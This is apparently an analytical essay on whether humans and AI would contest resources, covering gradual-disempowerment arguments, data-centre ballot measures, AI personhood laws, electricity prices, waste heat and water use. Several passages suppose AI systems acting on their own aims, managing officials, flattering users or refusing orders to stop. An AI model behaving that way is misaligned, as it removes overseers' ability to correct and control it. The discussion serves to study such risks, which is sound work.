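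The two readings are compatible, since a government can be generous to people who have little say in how it governs. But people can't rely on that generosity if they can't enforce it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so it probably matters that democracy came first. This supports the token-tax paper's advice to tax AI early, before governments lose their reasons to listen to voters.

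### Whether power would pass to AI or to a few people

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he thinks power would then go to a small number of people, not to AI. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, competition among copies could push those wages down to the cost of upkeep, and governments could tax the rest.

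Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI systems did what their developers intended, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended aims.

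Defenders of the original argument reply that a government's AI systems would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics of this comparison respond that the way English kings lost power looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

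The royal example does support part of the mechanism, because Charles I needed taxes that Parliament could refuse to grant, and this gave Parliament leverage. But Parliament had aims of its own and was willing to withhold the money. An AI system that collects taxes and never withholds its work gains no such leverage, however much the state depends on it. Similarly, foreign workers do much of the labour in the Gulf states but have gained little political power from it. Dependence on AI gives leverage to whoever can withdraw or redirect the system, probably the company that supplies it or the official who controls it. Authority would pass to the AI systems only if they acted on aims of their own, or if people gradually stopped directing them.

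Davidson sketches how people might come to cede resources to AI. Companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. Users come to accept AI systems spending some resources on their own preferences, and those who object hand over less to AI and fall behind. Davidson found this version of the argument more convincing than he had expected, though he still worries more about AI that seeks power outright. He also argues that a slow change would give people time to respond. That is true as long as voting and protest still work, but the original argument expects both to weaken.

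Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment reduce people to onlookers and include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology often organise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest, but this answers Jedlička's objection only for a late stage, and resistance might change the course of events before then. The conflict Jedlička imagines is between two groups of people, those whose livelihoods depend on the growth of AI and those who have lost theirs to it.

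### Moravec's robots without votes

Moravec expected humans to stay in control because robots would have no vote. He saw "no precedent or motivation" for giving them one, and thought the vote would be among the few advantages humans had left. Voters' main job would be to make sure that robot industries kept paying for their pensions. They could have a disobedient company punished by other companies, or have its software altered directly. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very intelligent machines in this position, because a robot, unlike an enslaved human, could be built to enjoy it.

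His account has two weaknesses. Companies could leave a community that taxed them too heavily, so competition between communities would limit what voters could demand. Companies would also study human psychology to sell things, and come to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". If the companies that voters are supposed to control also shape what voters want, voting protects people much less than it seems to.

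*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a holder of power alongside people, states and businesses, similarly warns that the state's authority comes to depend on AI systems if they decide what citizens see before officials have noticed a new story. The other three can still push back. People can refuse to use AI, states can ban it or switch it off, and businesses control its training and ownership.

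Some lawyers rely on the vote, as Moravec did. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" as part of a scheme for holding AI agents liable, and considers the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment. It answers in part that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may be right for some time, but it assumes that governments will keep doing what voters ask, which is the point in dispute.

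### Data centres on the ballot

For now, votes can restrict where AI grows. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40. They approved 27 measures, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 40 results only expressed an opinion. But in Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused four rezonings that would have opened residential land to data centres.

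In Grove City, Ohio, developers must now get voters' approval for any project that would take up more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. This is a small example of political authority determining access to other resources, since one local rule covers land, energy and water.

The result of 40 out of 41 probably overstates the opposition, since towns are more likely to hold a vote where opponents have already organised. Other evidence suggests the opposition is still broad. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Opponents have also stopped projects without a ballot. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed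 $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, though a delay may cost a company little.

Data centres also featured in races for higher office. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which may cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa won the state's governorship after urging the sitting governor to impose a moratorium, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, treats hostility to data centres as the main lesson of the election. The local measures are better evidence of that hostility, because voters may have had other reasons to choose Democrats, who won many races that year.

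In all these cases the contest is among humans, not with the AI systems that will run in the data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. Ruddock quotes a Texas organiser who complained that the officials closing schools were "also giving billions to data centers". Developers support the data centres, as do residents and officials who want the jobs and the property tax.

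Governments also disagree about which of them should make the rules. President Donald Trump warned states not to regulate AI, and six months later more states were regulating it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). This too is a contest among humans, and its outcome matters because a town that bans data centres can't stop the next town from welcoming them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty between countries. If only some countries hold AI back, those with the strongest economies may end up being the ones where people have the least power.

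AI companies and their backers also spend money on these questions. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. People direct this spending and disagree with one another, but it shows that an organisation without a vote can still influence an election. Denying robots the vote would therefore not keep them out of politics if they controlled money.

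### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, and several American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons too. Idaho's ban took effect in July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists as enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, programs and any type of machine from its definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

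The practical worry behind these laws is mostly about other humans, though the laws look like the first moves in a contest between humans and AI. Legislators don't want companies to escape liability by blaming their software, and the Kentucky proposal would stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. A Washington State bill lists AI among the things that can't have legal status, along with weather and atmospheric gases. That bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

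The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises laws that ban AI personhood because they contain no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering the question as the science changes. A later legislature could still repeal them, so they also protect humans less than they seem to. In Korinek's model, humans survive if machines never own property, and a ban on personhood partly achieves this. However, an AI system could still run a company whose human owners take no part in its decisions, and the company, as a legal person, could own property.

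### Signs that authority is passing to AI

Legislators in several states and in Congress have disclosed that they use AI to draft bills. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Drafting alone is weak evidence that authority has moved to AI, since legislators have long relied on staff and lobbyists for their wording. Stronger evidence would be that legislators could no longer judge a draft and reject it.

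| Development | Who gains authority |
|---|---|
| A company persuades a state to overturn a town's ban on data centres | The company's owners and the state government |
| Most tax revenue comes from AI profits | Whoever owns the AI or can switch it off |
| Legislators pass AI-written laws that they can't check | Whoever trained or instructs the AI, or the AI itself if it has aims of its own |
| An AI system chooses which candidates a company funds, and no human can overrule it | The AI system |
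| An AI-run company keeps its profits and answers to no human owner | The AI system, as far as the law protects the company |
| Officials order an AI system to stop and can't make it do so | The AI system |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how complex legislation has become, how far courts, policymakers and security forces rely on AI, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The complexity of laws seems the least useful measure, because humans already write incomprehensible laws without AI. The influence of democratic procedures is a better one, and it can be observed in what happens to the bans of November 2026. If developers get them repealed by lobbying, some humans will have defeated others. Authority will have passed to AI if governments want to enforce such limits but can't, because the AI systems that run their administration won't cooperate.

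An AI system that obeys officials may look the same as one that has learned to manage them, as long as the system and the officials agree. Governments could learn more by sometimes overruling their AI systems as a test, and by checking that human staff can still collect taxes and run the police without AI.

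## Whether energy limits both humans and AI

Energy is the resource that writers most often expect humans and AI to contest. Omohundro's chess robot seeks it, Moravec's robot industries bid for it, and Smith would limit data centres partly to protect the supply. Humans and AI both need energy, but they take it in different forms, and a shortage of one form doesn't have to mean a shortage of another.

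### Food, fuel and electricity

A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, which nothing can replace, so food energy is an essential resource. The world economy uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, which is 2,500 watts for each of eight billion people. Most of that energy is substitutable. For example, a house can get its heat from gas, wood or electricity. AI needs electricity delivered to chips, and any power source can supply it.

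Humans and AI depend on some of the same fuel, power lines and land for energy. Natural gas heats homes, is the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser, and drives turbines that power data centres. Households and data centres share power lines. Sunlit land can hold crops or solar panels. AI can therefore make food scarcer by using gas or land that would otherwise help produce it. By a rough calculation, a hectare of wheat at the world's average yield provides a year's food energy for about 15 people, while a solar farm on the same hectare could run 50 to 100 AI chips.

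Energy less clearly limits the human population. If it did, the Braunton Burrows test implies that population should grow when people get more energy, but birth rates are low in most countries that use a lot of energy per person. Energy probably limits human numbers only where people are so poor that food and fuel take much of their income. Elsewhere it limits how well people live. Higher energy prices matter for population limits mainly because they push more people toward subsistence.

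### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17 percent more than the year before, and consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still contributed more to the growth in world electricity demand.

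| | Electricity used by data centres | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.5% |
| World, 2030 (forecast) | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| United States, 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| United States, 2030 (forecast) | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) | 11.8% (range 9.5 to 15.3%) |

The world figures come from the IEA. The American ones come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They used shipment data to estimate how many servers and AI chips will be running each year, multiplied these numbers by the power each machine draws, and added the electricity for cooling and other equipment. The American estimates depend heavily on how hard the machines work. If the AI servers that answer users' requests ran at 30 percent of capacity instead of 20, and drew 30 percent of their rated power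 when idle instead of 20, the total for 2030 would rise by a fifth, to 782 TWh.

The American and world forecasts are hard to reconcile, because 649 TWh would be two thirds of the IEA's world total. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues did not model shortages of grid power. Their forecast is closer to what the industry would use if it could get the electricity, whereas the IEA allows for delays in supplying power and chips. Even on the higher American forecast, other users add about twice as much demand as data centres do between 2024 and 2030.

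Better efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and people have begun to use AI for both. Efficiency also lowers AI's R*, since a chip that does more with each kilowatt-hour can still break even when electricity is expensive.

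### What has happened to power prices

PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, serving 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In its capacity auctions, power plants sell a promise to be available when demand peaks in a future year. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the daily price of a megawatt of capacity in successive auctions: $28.92 for the year beginning in mid-2024, then $269.92, $329.17, $333.44 and, in July 2026, $325.

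The last three prices equaled a cap that PJM had set in coordination with governors and federal regulators. Without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $32 a year at the price of $28.92 and about $356 at the price of $325, if the supplier passes on the full cost. A data centre drawing one gigawatt would pay about $119 million a year at the higher price. Such a centre costs about $7.5 billion a year on Forethought's figures, so capacity would be 1.6 percent of its budget. The same price increase could be a serious burden for a poor household and hardly noticeable to the data centre, which is the danger Moravec described.

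Joseph Bowring, whose company monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction to data centres, along with 46 percent of the charges from the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Spread over 67 million people, $6.3 billion is $94 per person. The burden on households is smaller, because data centres pay part of it themselves and long-term contracts protect some buyers from the auction price.

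Capacity is also only part of a bill. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale costs for the year had reached $56.7 billion by August, up 46 percent. Even if the data centres' 9 percent of costs were all new, it would explain less than a third of the increase. PJM (2025) expected the capped price in the previous year's auction to add 1.5 to 5 percent to some customers' bills.

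Data centres seem to have lowered household electricity rates across the country. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data-centre capacity cut residential rates by about 0.4 percent. They also estimate that the growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rate by 6 percent. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies.

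Developers may choose states where power is getting cheaper anyway. To account for this, the study predicted each state's data centres from the length of highway it received in a 1947 federal plan. That length should have no effect of its own on recent electricity prices after allowing for population and economic output. The plan predicts data centres only weakly, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a test suited to weak predictors still rejected the hypothesis that data centres had raised rates on average.

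Fixed costs explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility spends $600 million a year on plants and power lines, sells 10 TWh and pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel. Its customers pay 10 cents, of which 6 cents cover the fixed costs. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the existing plants can supply it, the fixed costs fall to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone pays 9 cents. But if the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new plants, everyone pays about 10.7 cents. The price goes up whenever the extra fixed costs exceed $120 million a year.

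*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates how data centres affect wholesale electricity prices. It models 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units hour by hour. In each region, the model runs the cheapest units first until supply meets demand, and the price is the cost of the last unit needed. In 2025 the average gas unit cost $47 per megawatt-hour to run and the average oil unit $356, so a small increase in demand can raise the price sharply when gas runs short. Comparing model runs with and without data centres suggests that they have raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide, and that prices could rise 20 percent by 2028 with moderate construction or 50 percent if most proposed centres open and are heavily used.

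These results are compatible. Kay and colleagues study how data centres affect prices when the power plants stay the same, and they leave out the savings from spreading fixed costs. Watten and colleagues include those savings and the new plants that growing demand attracts. But their data end in 2024, before PJM ran short, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), written for a trade group of data-centre companies, reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres in the past. But it cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after the first data centre arrived. It also attributes about half of PJM's first big jump in capacity prices to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the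 rest to causes such as plant closures and new market rules. A fair reading is that data centres make electricity cheaper for others where the grid has spare capacity and more expensive where it doesn't, and that fewer places now have any.

### Why a delayed connection is not a limit on supply

Capacity at the grid operator PJM looks at first sight like a fixed factor. Its price has risen elevenfold since the 2024/2025 auction, yet the July auction brought in only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to old ones (PJM 2026). The auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. PJM expects to keep supplying power, but with smaller reserves and more risk.

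Making more equipment and building more power lines can add the missing capacity, whereas land is fixed in supply. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, which covers the previous auction, attributes the shortfall to a surge in data-centre demand and slow global supply chains. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with delays lasting years. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) compares counties from 2010 to 2024 and identifies a "grid construction lag" three years after a county's first data centre.

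A lag of this kind can produce a shortage that lasts for decades. Suppose power companies take three years to build plants and plan only for current demand. If data-centre demand grows 14 percent a year, as the IEA forecasts, it will be 1.5 times as large when the plants open, and they will cover two thirds of it. At 50 percent growth, they will cover only 30 percent. The shortfall lasts as long as demand keeps growing at that rate. When growth stops, the plants already under construction close the gap within three years, whereas a shortage caused by a physical limit on supply would remain.

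History also suggests that electricity supply is not fixed. Watten and colleagues point out that American demand grew in the second half of the twentieth century while real prices fell. Some of the present delay comes from rules and uncertainty, which governments can change. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* finds that investors hesitate because they can't tell how many data centres will open or how PJM will reform its market. The price cap protects households but reduces what a new plant can earn.

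It is uncertain whether electricity limits AI now. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027, and more power would not help a company that can't get chips. But some American developers clearly would use more power if they could get it, since they are building their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that such plants may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, although a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

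A temporary shortage can still harm people who can't pay their bills while it lasts, and PJM's shortage may last a long time. The grid operator thinks data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. That is nearly half the capacity it has secured for 2028.

Several proposals would divide the supply between data centres and everyone else. Bowring wants data centres to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in separate auctions, under 15-year contracts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that he and state ratepayer advocates have also urged PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it removes data centres from the forecast. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises, but Bowring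 says PJM's rules make that impossible.

Under another PJM plan, "Connect and Manage", large new users could connect to the grid but would have to operate flexibly when supply was tight. This is resource partitioning by time, because capacity that households need on the hottest afternoons stands idle on a mild night. It works as long as the grid has idle hours. If data centres needed more power than the plants could produce even at night, someone would have to build more plants or turn customers away.

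### How many doublings remain

Exponential growth makes even a large supply look small after enough doublings. If data centres now draw 0.055 TW on average, the number of doublings needed to reach some larger power P, in terawatts, is

n = log₂(P / 0.055)

The table gives the result for four levels. One column of years assumes that consumption grows at the rate in the IEA's forecast to 2030, doubling about every 5.2 years. The other assumes that it grows 50 percent a year, as it did for AI-focused data centres in 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

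| Level | Power | Doublings | Years at the forecast rate | Years at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy used by human bodies | 0.8 TW | 3.9 | 20 | 7 |
| All human energy use today | 20 TW | 8.5 | 44 | 15 |
| One watt of heat per square metre of Earth | 510 TW | 13.2 | 68 | 23 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 21.6 | 111 | 37 |

The starting figure covers all data centres, including those that don't run AI. If AI used only a quarter of their electricity, each count of doublings would rise by two.

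These dates are not forecasts. At Forethought's prices, 20 TW of data centres would cost about $150 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces. The growth would therefore stop well before then for lack of money, unless AI became much cheaper to build or made the economy much larger. Advanced AI might do both, and the table shows how soon it would then outgrow even enormous energy supplies.

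The first row also leaves out the sunlight that crops need, only about a thousandth of which becomes food. The world's cropland receives roughly 3,000 TW of sunlight and produces animal feed, fibre and fuel as well as food. AI would begin to compete for this light when farmland became valuable as a site for solar panels, long before AI needed all the sunlight on Earth. The last row is an unreachable maximum because air, clouds and bright ground reflect about 30 percent of the light and most of the rest falls on oceans.

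### The heat that energy use leaves behind

Nuclear fusion or another new source could in principle supply more energy than the sunlight that falls on land. But nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate away. Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so using 510 TW would add about one watt of heat per square metre. Present energy use of 20 TW adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre.

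The effect on temperature follows from the same fourth-power law as the heat lost by a satellite's radiators. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount at an effective temperature of 255 kelvins. To radiate one more watt per square metre, an increase of 0.42 percent, it must be about 0.1 percent warmer, or 0.27°C. Feedbacks roughly triple the eventual warming to about 0.8°C, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

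In *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that human activity had added about 2.7 watts of heating per square metre by 2019, mostly through greenhouse gases. Waste heat alone would match that if people and machines used nearly 1,400 TW, about 70 times as much energy as today. Greenhouse gases are therefore by far the larger problem for now, and AI that runs on gas or coal adds to it. Much of the carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, whereas waste heat soon escapes to space when the machines stop.

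Waste heat is already much higher in some regions than the global average. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, estimated the heat from non-renewable energy at 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. Concentrated data centres would add to such hot spots.

*Long-Term Global Heating from Energy Usage* (Chaisson, 2008) calculated that if energy use keeps growing, heat from non-renewable energy could warm the planet by about 3°C well within 1,000 years, even without greenhouse gas emissions. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) found that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Both papers assume that energy use grows much more slowly than it does in data centres.

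The power source affects how much a given amount of electricity would heat the planet. A nuclear plant gives off about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, counting the electricity itself, so 510 TW of heat would allow only 170 TW of electricity. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Over dark forest or sea, it adds almost none. Desert sand reflects about a third of the light and a panel about a tenth, so a panel in a bright desert adds about one watt of heat for each watt of electricity. Computers in orbit radiate most of their heat straight to space.

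Someone could also make room for more machines by cooling the planet with mirrors or particles that reflect sunlight. Reflecting an extra 0.3 percent of incoming sunlight would offset one watt per square metre of heating. That would raise the limit, but people would then depend on whoever maintained the mirrors or particles, and the offset would have to grow with each doubling of energy use.

The more important difficulty is that heat would hurt humans more than AI. In some of Gause's cultures, accumulated waste held back one species of *Paramecium* more than another. Crops suffer when the climate warms by a few degrees, while chips can run at 80°C and would mainly need more cooling. An AI that cared nothing for humans would have little reason to stop at 510 TW. The heat limit protects people only if they can enforce it or the AI accepts it for their sake.

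### When both sides would run short

At present, energy only partly limits humans and AI. PJM's shortage delays some data centres and raises household prices, but it affects only one region, and more power plants and transmission lines can end it. If builders eventually keep up with demand, humans and AI could share a grid for decades without either running short, as related plants share the Arctic.

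On Earth, that peace would last only if AI's demand levelled off. A tenfold increase in supply would cover only 3.3 more doublings of demand, which would take 17 years at the IEA's forecast rate and less than six at 50 percent annual growth. Fusion or better solar panels would therefore postpone the overlap. More efficient chips might not even do that if cheaper computing led people to use much more of it.

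Human needs could also grow. If everyone alive used as much energy as an American, about 10 kilowatts, the total would be 80 TW, four times today's. That would add only 0.16 watts of heat per square metre, so the planet could support it alongside AI with limited demand, as long as AI did not use most of the energy the heat limit allows. AI with unlimited demand would eventually expand onto farmland and reach the heat limit, however much energy was available at the start.

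An energy source that only AI could use would help for longer, provided AI also stopped using the sources that humans need. Power in orbit doesn't guarantee that AI would stop, because an owner with enough chips would still profit from using cheap power on the ground.

Rules that give humans priority could remove the overlap even while AI kept growing elsewhere, but the rules would have to cover more than the grid. A data centre that had to disconnect during a heatwave could start its own gas turbines. If enough data centres did this, gas prices would rise, and farmers would pay more for fertiliser even though every household kept its electricity.

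## Whether water, land and materials can be shared or substituted

A data centre with its own gas turbines still needs a site, a way to get rid of heat, and metals and chips. Humans also need land and water, and they use many of the same metals. Whether humans and AI can share these resources depends largely on whether other resources can replace them. For example, a data centre can be cooled without water if it uses more electricity, but wheat can't grow without water.

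### How data centres use water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data centre removes in two stages. First, air or a liquid carries the heat away from the chips. Then the building releases it outdoors. This second stage largely determines how much water the centre needs.

In evaporative cooling, warm water trickles through a tower and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing the heat from each kilowatt-hour of electricity evaporates about 1.5 litres. Dry cooling evaporates no water. Fans blow outdoor air past hot pipes, as in a car radiator, often with additional refrigeration.

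In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates past the chips in sealed pipes. The loop still has to pass its heat to the outdoor air, which may or may not involve evaporating water. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, describe a data centre with closed-loop cooling that is under construction in Indiana. Even so, its owner has secured eight million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

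The choice of method makes an enormous difference. Priest and Solomon, in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, give these ranges for the company's data centres:

| Cooling method | Water per data centre, million gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Cooling towers that evaporate water all year | 198 to 304 |
| Evaporation in hot weather, dry cooling otherwise | 92 to 112 |
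| Outdoor air, with evaporation above 29.4°C | 0 to 79 |
| Refrigeration, or a closed loop with dry cooling | 0 |

Microsoft says that 90 percent of its data centres have "low- to zero-water" designs, but this includes centres cooled with outdoor air, which at the top of their range use more water than a typical large data centre. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) found a median of 44 million gallons a year across 65 facilities. Microsoft has used the closed-loop design with dry cooling for all its new plans since August 2024. By mid-2026, the design was still limited to the Fairwater site and identical ones under construction, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft says new AI hubs slash water use to restaurant levels*.

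Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues cite company figures showing that evaporative cooling needs 25 to 35 percent less power, especially at the summer peak. The difference over a year is smaller. For the same computing, one company's mostly dry-cooled data centre in Nevada uses 6 to 10 percent more electricity than another that relies heavily on evaporation. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) calls the yearly increase "nominal".

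Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, and generating that electricity takes water, so some of the water use moves from the data centre to the power supply. American data centres account for about 4.5 litres of water at power plants and reservoirs for each kilowatt-hour they use. If dry cooling raises a centre's electricity use by 8 percent, that adds 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of original use. Evaporative cooling in an AI data centre takes about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, so dry cooling still saves around four fifths of that water, and nearly all of it if the extra power comes from wind or solar.

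### National totals

Published figures for water use can differ a hundredfold because some count withdrawals and others count consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. The table gives both in billions of gallons a year. The figures for farms, power plants and public supply come from *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20*, by the US Geological Survey (USGS).

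| User | Withdrawn | Consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crop irrigation | 38,500 | 27,600 |
| Power plants, fresh water only | 30,200 | 1,060 |
| Public water supply | 12,900 | 1,540 |
| Data centres, direct use in 2023 | About 23 | 17 |
| Data centres, direct use in 2030 (projected) | 80 to 150 | 60 to 110 |

The 17 billion gallons for 2023 is an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), which put the 2014 figure at a third of that. The withdrawal figure beside it assumes that data centres consume three quarters of the water they withdraw. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* gives current direct consumption as 17 to 19 billion gallons. The 2030 projection is from Han and colleagues, who think steady efficiency improvements could halve it.

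These amounts are small compared with what farming uses. Arizona's alfalfa growers alone use about 423 billion gallons a year, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. All US data centres together consumed 4 percent of that amount on site in 2023, and the highest projection for 2030 is about a quarter of it.

Indirect use is larger, at an estimated 211 billion gallons in 2023. Berkeley Lab calculated this by multiplying the 176 TWh that data centres used that year by the water consumed per kilowatt-hour in the regions that supplied them. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) argues that the estimate may need adjusting because it leaves out on-site power and contracts to buy power from particular plants, many of which are wind or solar farms. Berkeley Lab acknowledges this gap.

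The total also includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which is another reason for caution. Data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. The same share of the water that power plants consume, by USGS's figures, is only 47 billion gallons. Reservoir evaporation probably explains most of the difference between that and the total. The reservoirs also store water for farms and cities, and about as much would evaporate from them if every data centre closed.

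### Where the 10.4 million acre-feet came from

In September 2026, Amir (2026) reported that data centres in just seven American states "consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water", more than all of California's cities. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so this would be 3.4 trillion gallons, nearly 200 times Berkeley Lab's estimate of direct water use by all US data centres.

The number began as an estimate by Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental risks. Its summary, reprinted in Maven's Notebook's *Water Behind the Watts* (2026), says data centres in seven states depend on 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water each year "for electricity". Bloomberg Law converted this to acre-feet and compared it with the 8 million acre-feet that California's cities need, according to Aquafornia's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026). Amir's report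 has "consume" where the Ceres summary has "depend on". But Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the estimate as withdrawals, most of which return to the river.

Two differences account for most of the gap. Counting the water used to generate electricity instead of the water used for cooling multiplies the total by about 12, according to Berkeley Lab's figures. Counting withdrawals instead of consumption multiplies it by about another 28, because power plants withdraw that many times more fresh water than they consume. The combined factor is roughly 350, but the seven states hold only about half the country's data centres, so their total should be around 175 times the direct national figure. This estimate is close to the actual gap partly by luck, because dams don't have the same ratio of withdrawals to consumption as plants that burn fuel.

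Dams may also have inflated the estimate. California accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons of it, mainly because of hydropower. The estimate presumably counts water that passes through turbines and flows on, perhaps to the next dam. Evaporation from reservoirs, which ESG Dive mentions, can't be the main explanation. If data centres use about 4 percent of California's electricity, the same method would give 35 trillion gallons (over 100 million acre-feet) for all the state's electricity, which is more water than all of California's rivers carry in an average year. The estimate is also rough because only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in the study had reported their water use, and Ceres estimated the rest.

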